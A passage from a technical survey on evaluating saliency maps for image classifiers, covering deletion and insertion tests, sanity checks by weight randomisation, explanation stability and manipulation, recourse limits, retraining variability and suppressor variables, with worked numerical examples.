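gain = area with least relevant first − area with most relevant first

For the four patches, the gain is 0.675 − 0.325 = 0.35, and random orders average 0. If a harsher fill lowers the score by a further 0.1 as soon as it covers any patch, the areas fall to about 0.59 and 0.24, but their difference is still 0.35. Blücher and colleagues report that the gain ranked methods consistently across 40 ways of replacing pixels.

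The subtraction removes only the damage that is the same for every patch. The test still fails when the fill alone ruins the prediction, because both curves then drop sharply and their difference is close to 0.

### Seven methods on breast scans

This happened in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study of September 2026. It used 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. A transformer processed each scan as a series of slices. Its accuracy on the 116 test scans was only 0.57, although it separated malignant scans from the others fairly well.

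Two of the seven explanation methods, last-layer attention and attention rollout, use only the network's attention, which controls how much each patch draws on the others. They produce the same map for a scan whatever the class. The other five (Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout, GMAR, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM) use gradients and produce a map for a particular class.

The researchers removed patches in steps of 5% and compared four replacements. The scans were scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. "Black" was −10 and "white" was +10, both beyond anything in the test scans. The third replacement was the lowest intensity in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, blocks all attention to a patch, so that it drops out of the computation. The deletion areas for the class-specific methods, where lower is better, were

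| Method | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| GMAR (both variants) | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.445 and 0.447 for the two GMAR variants with attention masking.)

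With black patches, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, compared with 0.176 with attention masking, and every method's 95% interval overlapped with the random one. The scores in the black column are also just above 1/3. If a network gave the same three probabilities for every scan, the area averaged over the three classes would be exactly 1/3, so the black patches seem to have wiped out the prediction almost at once, wherever they were.

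The paper concludes that methods look similar to random under fixed-intensity replacement. This is true for black, but with white, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were clearly better than random. Filling with the scan's lowest intensity separated the methods almost as well as attention masking did. The problem therefore seems to be fill values far outside the normal range, rather than the use of a constant.

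The order of the methods changed as well. Gradient attention rollout was narrowly ahead of Grad-CAM with black, but behind it with white and with the lowest intensity. The two tied with attention masking. Over the first 30% of the removal, rollout led again, with 0.110 to Grad-CAM's 0.117. Among the weaker methods, Grad-SAM was slightly better than HiResCAM at deletion but worse at insertion, where it scored 0.525 to HiResCAM's 0.583. A random order scored 0.505 at insertion.

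The researchers averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes to compare these methods fairly with the two attention methods. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than last-layer attention (0.407) and close to random. Much of Grad-CAM's success therefore came from explaining the class whose confidence the test tracked. Its maps also looked less convincing than the others. In the paper's malignant example, every class-specific method marked the lesion, but Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse.

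### Scrambling the network instead of the image

The checks of Adebayo and colleagues leave the image unchanged, which avoids creating strange images. In one check, they randomised the weights of Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the output down, and in a variant they randomised one layer at a time. In another, they trained each network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the checks, but guided backpropagation failed.

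Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed too. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the correlation between old and new maps dropped to 0 almost immediately when it included plus and minus signs. When it used only absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of the junco remained visible after several stages.

This happens because the method multiplies the gradients by the input. For example, multiplying four pixels (0, 0, 1, 1) from a digit on a black background by the random gradients (0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.6) gives (0, 0, 0.5, −0.6). Other random gradients would change the last two numbers, but the first two would still be 0, so the map always shows the digit.

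Edges appear for a different reason. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a one-layer network that slides a 3-by-3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions around it gave a positive result. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. People recognise objects by their outlines, so a map of edges appears to mark the object, and a viewer who expects the network to use the object takes the map as confirmation.

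### Why noise does well on the check

The check's requirement is hard to dispute, but several researchers have questioned how Adebayo and colleagues measured it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that the tasks they chose confounded the results. A method that does depend on the network may still fail because the task allows its maps to change very little.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from two conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do badly on the randomization check, but when Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, both methods clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Most of the team had co-invented layer-wise relevance propagation and had a stake in the outcome, but their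 two main arguments can be checked independently.

The first concerns the similarity measure. The structural similarity index, which Adebayo and colleagues used along with rank correlations, compares two maps A and B patch by patch and contains the factor

(2σ_AB + c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and c is a small constant. For two unrelated noise patterns the covariance is 0. With variances of 1 and c = 0.01, the factor is about 0.005, which counts as an almost complete change. A method that returns fresh random numbers each time therefore does as well as possible. Gradients of deep networks look much like noise, and this alone improves their results.

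The second argument is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map has to leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that when a group of strong signals makes a positive contribution to a randomised unit, an equally large group of signals one tenth as strong outweighs it only about 3% of the time. In networks like ResNet, connections that bypass a layer carry the old signal past the random weights. Randomising one late layer of a ResNet-34 left its raw scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should barely have changed.

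Binder and colleagues conclude that the check can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but cannot rank methods that pass. That seems right, but their own blurring test can rank methods without establishing that their maps depend on the weights. Blurring an object's edges would probably hurt any competent network's performance, so a map that traces edges can do well on the test without reflecting much about the particular network.

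Two of the critics, Weber and Lapuschkin, then helped to fix the check. The fixes first appeared in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tested them at greater length. The "smooth" version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes most of the advantage that noise gives a map. With this version, the maps of gradient-based methods looked much more alike before and after randomisation, while those of guided backpropagation hardly changed.

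The "efficient" version compares only the original network with a completely random one. It sorts a map's values into bins and computes the entropy, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives 0.25. By this measure, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. But the entropy ignores where the values are. If a map changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), the high value moves to a different pixel but the entropy stays the same.

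Hedström and colleagues also scored the checks for reliability. A reliable check's results should stay the same under small disturbances and change under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original check scored between 0.52 and 0.69, the smooth version between 0.53 and 0.69, and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74. A map of random numbers didn't always rank last in the efficient version. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues consider all the methods to pass the yes-or-no check, including guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues had failed guided backpropagation for changing too little, so even a yes-or-no check depends on someone deciding how much change is enough.

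### How far the tests agree

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 measures of map quality, six of them for faithfulness. They applied the measures to nine real methods and three dummies: random numbers, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image. They tested two networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and one network on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images.

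The rankings were compared using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. No two faithfulness measures agreed significantly in all three settings. The closest pair on ImageNet, two measures that correlate relevance with the fall in score, had τ values of 0.82 and 0.73. With a white fill, τ was −0.67 between pixel-flipping and a measure of whether the score rises steadily as pixels are restored, so their rankings were largely reversed.

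Even within a single measure, the rankings depended on the fill. Pixel-flipping rankings made with different fills sometimes had a correlation below 0.2. A variant that removes whole patches gave correlations above 0.85, which is a practical reason to prefer patches.

None of the six faithfulness measures consistently placed all three dummies near the bottom. On ResNet-50, both pixel-flipping and the patch variant ranked the random map well. The central blob came first or last on one measure, depending on the image collection. Stassin and colleagues treat every good rank for a dummy as a fault of the measure. This is fair for the random map, but photographers usually put the object in the middle, so a central blob may cover pixels that the network uses. The random map also did well on the weight-randomisation check, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument.

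Some disagreement between the measures is expected, because they reward different properties. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maess, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two properties of a map, its freedom from irrelevant noise and its ability to differ between classes. The paper finds that pixel-flipping only partly captures the trade-off between them.

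### Each test favours its own definition

The three-pixel classifier, which reads pixel 2 if pixel 1 is white and pixel 3 if it is black, shows that the disagreement would remain even if every test worked perfectly. The image is (1, 1, 1), which scores 1, and the fill is black. Of the six possible orders, one is best at deletion and another at insertion:

| Order, most relevant first | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
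|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/6 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 5/6 |

Deletion favours pixel 2, because the score falls as soon as it is removed. Insertion favours pixel 3, which alone is enough for a score of 1 on a black background. The classifier doesn't read pixel 3 in the complete image, and reads it during insertion only because the black fill has flipped the switch. The symmetric relevance gain is 1/3 for both orders, so it doesn't distinguish between them. With a white fill the image never changes, so every order gets the same score.

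Both tests measure correctly, but deletion measures the power to change the answer and insertion measures a form of sufficiency. A map computed from the same definition as the test has an advantage. The Shapley values of this image, (0, 3/8, 1/8), give the order that wins at deletion. A map that rates each pixel by the score it achieves alone on black puts pixel 3 first and has the advantage at insertion. RDE's early lead in its ordering test came from the same kind of advantage. A program could even search directly for the order with the smallest deletion area and win at deletion without any other idea of relevance.

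The tests are still useful despite this circularity. If someone wants to know which patches the classifier can't do without, a map that minimises the deletion area is a good answer, and the test shows how well the program minimised that area. But the score isn't evidence that this was the right question. It is more informative when the test differs from what the method optimised. For example, if a map computed with noise also does well when tested with blur, the map probably reflects more than a peculiarity of noise.

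### What a good score shows

With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion area on the breast scans was 0.336, against 0.512 for a random order. On average over 116 scans, then, blocking the patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest reduced this network's confidence sooner than blocking random ones. The map for any one patient may still be wrong, since a good average is possible even if the map fails on some scans. To check a single scan, one can compare the map's deletion curve with the curves of many random orders on that scan. The score also doesn't show that the marked patches contain a lesion, or that a patch twice as bright matters twice as much.

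A bad score is harder to interpret because the test itself may be at fault. When patches of the image were replaced with black, even the best maps scored badly because of the black fill. The test therefore needs to include replacing patches in a random order as a baseline. If no method beats that baseline, the test may be unable to detect a good map.

Researchers can also choose the fill that makes their own method look best. *MambaLIFT* (November 2026), a paper on explaining an image network called VMamba, guards against this by choosing a mean-colour fill in advance. Its main test uses the difference between the two areas on 1,000 images. The researchers then repeated the test with a blurred fill, keeping the maps unchanged. The ranking still affects what the result means, because it uses absolute values. A pixel that is strong evidence against the class therefore counts as highly relevant,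 and removing it first can raise the score.

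## Testing whether a map is stable

A removal test scores a map for one image and one trained network. It doesn't measure whether the map would look the same with a little more camera noise or after the network was retrained.

### Stability of the map and of the answer

Researchers use the word "stability" for three different demands. Image stability means that small changes to the image change the map only slightly. For a map φ, one can measure how badly this fails at an image x by

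the largest value of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

over nearby images x′ that get the same answer. The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, so the ratio says how far the map moves per unit of change in the image.

Retraining stability means that two networks trained in the same way have similar maps. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measure it by the share of the k highest-ranked parts that the two maps have in common:

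overlap = (number of parts in both top-k lists) / k

Answer stability concerns the classifier's response to a yes-or-no map. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, call a set S of marked parts stable if

class of x_T = class of x_S for every set T that contains S

where x_S is the image with everything outside S set to zero. Restoring unmarked parts then never changes the answer. This is weaker than sufficiency, because each unmarked part is either zero or has its original value. For the three-pixel classifier at (1, 0, 1), the set {1} is stable, since the answer stays 0 whichever other pixels return. But {1} isn't sufficient, since turning pixel 2 white would flip the answer.

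### Attacks that change only the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou's *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), as Apicella and colleagues summarise it, calls an interpretation fragile if someone can construct an image that looks the same and gets the same prediction but has a substantially different explanation. In the same year, Dombrowski and colleagues showed in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* that an attacker can manipulate explanations, and they attributed this to the curvature of the score.

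A two-pixel score shows how this works:

f(x) = x1 + 0.002 · sin(1,000 · x2)

When pixel 2 is black, the gradient map is (1, 2), so pixel 2 ranks first. Brightening pixel 2 to 0.0016, less than half a brightness level in an ordinary image file, raises the score by only 0.002, but the map becomes (1, 0) and pixel 1 ranks first. The ranking changes because the ripple, though too small to matter for the score, is steep enough to dominate the derivative.

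For any smooth score, the gradient map can move by at most

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖

where K is the largest curvature between the two images. In the example K is 2,000, which leaves plenty of room for an attack. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* derives a version of this bound for a one-layer network, whose score is H(w·x) for a weight vector w and a smooth function H. There, K is the largest curvature of H times ‖w‖². But that network is too simple to explain the attacks. Its gradient is always w multiplied by a single number, so changing the image can rescale the map but can't change which pixels have the largest values.

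### Why a faithful map sometimes has to jump

Suppose a classifier's score is the brightness of the brighter of two pixels, max(x1, x2), which a network with ReLU units can compute exactly. At (0.51, 0.50) the gradient map is (1, 0), and at (0.49, 0.50) it is (0, 1). The image and the score barely change between these points, but the map has to switch from the first pixel to the second because the classifier now responds to the second.

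SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the image, gives steadier maps. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, they are about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53). These maps correctly describe the classifier's average behaviour in the neighbourhood, but they don't show that the classifier responds to only one pixel at each image. A map can therefore jump because the method is faulty or because the classifier's response really changes, and a stability score doesn't distinguish between the two.

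### Maps that tell a user what to change

The conflict is unavoidable if a map has to provide recourse, meaning that it has to show a person how to change the input to get a better outcome. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) study this case in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. The person can change the input by at most a distance δ and wants, for example, to raise the score by at least τ. A map provides recourse if, wherever such a change exists, the map is nonzero and points towards one. Its length doesn't otherwise matter.

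Their simplest example has a single input x, which can be any number, and the score x². Let δ = 1 and τ = 1/2. Moving right by 1 raises the score by (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1, which is enough if x is at least −1/4. By symmetry, moving left is enough if x is at most 1/4. The map, here a single number, therefore has to meet three conditions:

- below −1/4 it is negative, because only moving left works
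- above 1/4 it is positive, because only moving right works
- in between it can have either sign, but it can't be 0.

A continuous function that goes from negative to positive must equal 0 somewhere in between. Here that would have to happen between −1/4 and 1/4, where the third condition forbids a value of 0. So no map of this score can be continuous and always provide recourse.

The theorem extends this to nearly any goal that depends only on the old and new scores. For each such goal, there is a continuous score for which no map can do both. Unlike the theorem about complete and linear methods, this one applies however the map is computed.

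Fokkema and colleagues also give an example with photographs. A program accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. For one rejected picture, the gradient-based maps gave every pixel 0, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative number, and LIME, with the person and the background as its two parts, gave every pixel the same large positive number. None of these maps shows that darkening the background would have got the picture accepted. Brightening every pixel equally, as LIME's map suggests, doesn't increase the contrast.

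A method can avoid the conflict between stability and recourse by returning several possible directions instead of one. Another option is to restrict the classifier so that the inputs with the desired outcome form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The closest such input is then unique and moves continuously with x. For example, directions into a disc, which is convex, never jump, whereas directions out of it jump at the centre, where every way out is equally short. Fokkema and colleagues consider this restriction too severe for most practical models, and would rather give up stability than recourse when recourse is the purpose.

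The theorem doesn't apply to a map meant only to report sensitivity. For example, the gradient of x² is 2x, which is continuous and gives the correct sensitivity everywhere. At x = 0 the gradient is 0, which is correct but is no use as advice on which way to change x.

### Training a network to have steadier maps

Since the sharp turns are in the classifier, one can try to train a classifier with fewer of them. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* tested this with adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. The maps became sparser and changed less under random noise. The paper measures sparsity by the Gini index, which is 0 if relevance is spread evenly and close to 1 if it is all on a single pixel.

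The measure that got worse was relative output stability, which is

the largest value of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

over nearby images x′ with the same answer, where z is the list of raw scores and the division by φ(x) is pixel by pixel. A small floor keeps the denominator above zero. Lower values are better. The third version of each network in the table also blurs the output of an early layer during training and use:

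| Gradient maps | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST: output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10: Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette: Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette: output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

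The blur undid most of the damage on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10.

The ratio can get worse even when the map becomes steadier. Adversarial training aims to keep the classifier's output steady, which can shrink the denominator. For example, if the relative change in the map falls from 0.4 to 0.3 while the change in the raw scores falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio rises from 2 to 3. Sparse maps also have many values near zero, where a tiny absolute change is a large relative one. Reporting the two parts of the ratio separately would show how much of the increase comes from the map and how much from the scores.

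Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, or to 66.6% with the blur. It also produces a different classifier, so the new classifier's steadier maps are not evidence about the original classifier.

### Equally accurate networks with different maps

Apicella and colleagues examined the effect of repeating the training. They trained groups of 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The networks in a group differed in their initial weights, the order of the training images, the units that training randomly switched off (dropout), or all three. Accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. Yet for up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two networks of similar accuracy gave different answers.

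The study compared maps only where two networks predicted the same class, to separate differences in maps from differences in predictions. The maps came from the gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. Changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between maps more than changing the image order or dropout did, although the difference was smaller for images than for tabular data. Restricting the comparison to the most accurate networks made almost no difference for images.

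Apicella and colleagues suggest that the large number of pixel values may contribute to the weaker effect on images, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image is about 307 values, which makes accidental agreement more likely. But two random maps share 10% of their top 10% on average, however many values there are, so 10% is the baseline for judging an overlap.

If two networks rely on different pixels, faithful maps of them have to differ, so low overlap isn't necessarily a fault in the maps. Carter and colleagues' experiment suggests that networks do rely on different pixels, since the pixels that sufficed for one ResNet-18 were nearly useless to another.

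### No ranking is faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem. They consider rankings of features by importance and define three properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature j more relevance than feature k, the ranking puts j ahead of k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature of every pair ahead of the other. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom for additive attributions.)

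The theorem assumes that one model gives j more relevance than k and another, equally good model does the opposite. A complete ranking must place one above the other, so suppose it puts j first. If the ranking is stable, j also comes first for the second model. But faithfulness to that model requires k to come first, which is a contradiction.

If two pixels, x1 and x2, always match, a network that computes f = x1 and one that computes f = x2 give the same output on every image that can occur. With a black baseline, however, their correct maps of the image (1, 1) are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any fixed ranking of the two pixels is wrong for one of the networks.

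Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem with the proof checker Lean, but the proof is so short that the result depends mainly on the assumption, which they justify by symmetry. Suppose that swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and that nothing in the type of model favors either one. Every model then has a counterpart with the two inputs swapped, which is equally accurate and ranks the features in the opposite order. If the training procedure doesn't favor either feature, each order should appear half the time.

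Correlated features can keep a stable order of importance when one is clearly more important than the other. In 50 boosted-tree models of breast tumour measurements, two features with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped places at a rate of 48%. Two others with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance swapped at a rate of 2%. On a set of loan records with correlated but unequally important features, no order was unstable.

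One option is to give up stability and present a ranking as a description of one model. Another is to give up completeness by averaging the relevance over many models and reporting ties. The assumption also fails if the features are uncorrelated, if the training procedure favours certain features, or if it can produce only one model. Fixing every random choice in training makes the ranking reproducible but no less arbitrary. When Caraker and colleagues did this and varied only which rows of data each model saw, 45 of the 435 feature pairs were still unstable.

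Averaging can require many models. To get the order of two features right 95% of the time, one needs about

M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

models, where Δ is the average difference in relevance between the features and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. For the most unstable breast-cancer pair, Δ is about 0.15σ, so M is about 120. Caraker and colleagues also report that the flip rate for this pair fell from 30% with 25 models to 0% with 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because they had trained only 50 models, so an average over 50 would always use the same ones.

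The average also describes the training procedure rather than the model in use. For the matching pixels, it gives (1/2, 1/2), which is wrong for both networks, much like the even split from conditional replacement.

### From table columns to neighbouring pixels

Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and often about equally important. The theorem's short proof applies to them whenever two equally good networks rank two pixels in opposite orders. It is less certain that the symmetry argument applies. Caraker and colleagues apply it to neural networks on the grounds that one can swap the inputs, which works for a network that connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer. But a convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so another network of the same design may be unable to compute the same function with two pixels swapped. The theorem therefore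 doesn't guarantee that neighbouring pixels change places in the ranking half the time.

The closest evidence comes from 8-by-8-pixel images of the digits 0 and 1, where the ranking was unstable for 572 of the 2,016 pairs of pixels. But the models were boosted trees, and the pixels were ranked by their average importance over many images, whereas a heatmap shows their importance in a single image.

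Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for single images are on average at least as unstable as rankings over many images, because averaging over images removes some of the variation between models. However, averaging can also remove differences in importance between features. In the three-pixel classifier, pixels 2 and 3 are equally important across all images, so slight differences between trained copies could decide their overall order. On any single image, the switch determines which of the two pixels the classifier uses, so every accurate copy would give the same order.

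Which of two adjacent pixels ranks higher rarely matters to someone looking at a heatmap, since both belong to the same bright spot. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the total for a group of correlated features, which for images suggests rating patches instead of pixels. This doesn't help when the correlated parts are far apart, like the horse and the source tag. Averaging the maps of the two horse classifiers would have obscured the difference that showed the older one relied on the tag.

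### Certifying that the answer will hold

Answer stability is the only requirement that has a practical certificate. Xue and colleagues illustrate the need for one with a vision transformer and a photograph of a goldfish. The network still classified the image as "goldfish" when given only the 25% that SHAP ranked highest, but adding one more patch changed the classification to "axolotl".

Checking every way of adding patches is impossible for a large image, so they change the classifier. The smoothed classifier blanks out patches at random, keeping each one with probability λ, and averages the original network's probabilities over the resulting images. Adding a patch to the input can affect only the cases in which the patch survives the blanking. Each class probability therefore changes by at most λ. If the probabilities of the top two classes are p_A and p_B, the gap between them shrinks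 by at most 2λ per patch, and the answer is safe for up to

r = (p_A − p_B) / (2λ)

added patches. With λ = 1/8 and a gap of 0.80, r is 3.2, so any three patches can be added safely. The same formula, with the gap measured on the complete image, limits how many unmarked patches one can remove from it.

Computing the average exactly would normally require an enormous number of random masks. Xue and colleagues avoid this by using a single random number to choose which patches to keep. Each patch still has the right probability of being kept, but there are only 64 different masks to try.

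The guarantee covers little of the image. Since the gap can't exceed 1, λ = 1/8 covers at most four added patches out of 64. If the map marks 16 patches, a guarantee for every way of restoring the other 48 would have to allow for adding up to 24 patches to the marked ones and removing up to 24 from the complete image. By this formula, λ could then be at most 1/48, so the network would see only one or two patches at a time.

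Smaller values of λ also reduce accuracy, sharply for ResNet-50 and less for the vision transformer. In attacks on 250 images, the answer often stayed the same after changes to as many as half of the patches, so the certificates are much more conservative than necessary for typical images. The certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

Sampling gives a weaker guarantee without changing the classifier. The test adds random selections of unmarked patches to the marked ones and measures the share of selections for which the classifier's answer stays the same. About 1,060 selections are enough to estimate this share to within five percentage points with 99% confidence. But even if the answer stays the same in 99% of the samples, it may still change when one particular patch is added back, as happened with the goldfish.

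## Testing maps on data where the informative pixels are known

Nobody knows in advance which pixels of an ordinary photograph a network uses, so removal and stability tests can't check a map against a known answer. Researchers can instead make images in which only the pixels they choose depend on the class, train a classifier on them until it is accurate, and measure how much of each map falls on those pixels. The classifier must use at least some of them to do better than guessing, and a program can score the maps.

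### Questions about coloured shapes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced an early benchmark of this kind. Its pictures are computer-drawn scenes of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about them, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The relevant object depends on the question, so one picture can have several sets of informative pixels. The benchmark has 10,000 pictures, 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 harder questions, some of which require counting or comparing.

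The network answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly. For the correct answers, Arras and colleagues computed

mass accuracy = relevance on the target object / relevance on the whole image

They compared ten methods, including these:

| Method | Average mass accuracy |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 |
| Excitation backpropagation (a variant with one rule throughout) | 0.80 |
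| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.49 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 |

Grad-CAM and Deconvnet, a relative of guided backpropagation, did worst.

The ranking compares each method at its best, because Arras and colleagues tuned the methods on the benchmark itself. Integrated gradients reached 0.71 with an average-colour baseline but only 0.27 with a black one. The average colour is close to the grey of the background, so the background gets almost no relevance whatever the network does. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 with the settings its inventors recommend. A user with no answer key couldn't have found the best settings this way. (Samek is also one of the inventors of layer-wise relevance propagation.)

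### A background pixel that helps

In these scenes the background is useless to the network, so a good map is blank there. In real photographs, the background can be useful. The background of a cat picture shows how bright the light was, and a classifier can use this to correct the brightness of the cat, even if cats and dogs appear in the same light equally often. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the label by itself, but it helps to cancel noise in another input.

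Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed an example with only two features. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the features are

x1 = y + n1

x2 = n2

where n1 and n2 are normally distributed noise with mean 0. Let both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. One can think of x1 as the brightness of a spot on the object and x2 as the brightness of the background beside it, both measured relative to an average. Since x2 is independent of y, a classifier that sees only x2 has to guess.

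A linear classifier computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 and answers 1 if the result is positive. When both classes have normal noise with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class averages. The derivation has three steps:

1. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0).
2. The covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), all divided by 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.
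3. Multiplying the inverse by (2, 0) gives a multiple of (1, −0.8). Dividing by the length, √(1 + 0.64) = 1.28, gives weights of about (0.78, −0.62).

The result makes sense because the best guess of n1 from n2 is 0.8·n2, and subtracting this guess from x1 leaves y plus noise with a variance of 0.36 instead of 1. Accuracy rises from 84% with x1 alone to 95% with both features.

### Methods that mark the second feature

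For the image (1, 1), the score is 0.78 − 0.62 = 0.16, so the answer is 1. The gradient map is (0.78, −0.62). Integrated gradients from (0, 0), layer-wise relevance propagation and the Shapley value with marginal replacement all give the same map here. With conditional replacement, the Shapley value is about (0.41, −0.25), which still gives x2 a nonzero value.

Wilming and colleagues found nonzero relevance for the suppressor with several other methods too:

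- LIME
- deep Taylor decomposition
- partial dependence
- counterfactual explanations, which look for the nearest input with a different answer
- permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values between images.

Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor x2 can have more than twice the weight of x1 when the variances are unequal. The deletion test doesn't detect the problem either, because removing x2 makes the classifier worse.

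A few methods give the suppressor exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, uses the covariance between each feature and the score. For x2 this is 0.78·0.8 − 0.62·1, which is 0 apart from rounding. For x1, whose variance is 2 because it contains both the label and the noise, it is 0.78·2 − 0.62·0.8 = 1.06. Wilming and colleagues say such methods succeed because they use the correlations in the training data, which most other methods ignore.

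### Relevance to the label

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, want maps to have what they call the statistical association property:

if the relevance of x_j is not 0, then x_j and y are statistically dependent

Here y is the true label, not the classifier's prediction. A map can meet the condition even if it leaves out features that are associated with the label, but any map that marks x2 in the example violates it.

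Their main argument is that people use maps to draw conclusions about the world. Suppose a disease affects blood pressure and is equally common at all ages. Blood pressure also depends on age, so a good classifier corrects for age, and a map marks age as relevant. A doctor could easily conclude, wrongly, that age is a risk factor. In a hiring model, a map might mark sex as relevant because the model favours one sex, or because it subtracts a difference between the sexes from some other measurement, which makes its answer less dependent on sex.

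Haufe and colleagues question whether the classifier "uses" a suppressor. Across all images in the two-feature example, the score is statistically independent of x2, so images with bright backgrounds score no higher or lower than others. They also give a simpler case in which x1 = y − x2 and the classifier computes x1 + x2. If x2 changes in the world, x1 changes by the opposite amount, so the score stays the same.

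### Relevance to the classifier

The opposing view is that a map should describe the classifier, and the classifier's formula contains x2. Raising x2 from 1 to 1.5 while leaving x1 at 1 changes the score from 0.16 to −0.16, which changes the classifier's answer. Janzing and colleagues' argument about replacements also applies here, because a program's inputs cause its output however those inputs are correlated in the world.

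A map that leaves out the suppressor can also hide a risk. If the classifier is used with a new camera where the two noises are uncorrelated, subtracting x2 adds noise instead of removing it. Accuracy then falls from 95% to 78%, which is worse than the 84% from x1 alone. An engineer can anticipate this only by knowing that the classifier depends on x2.

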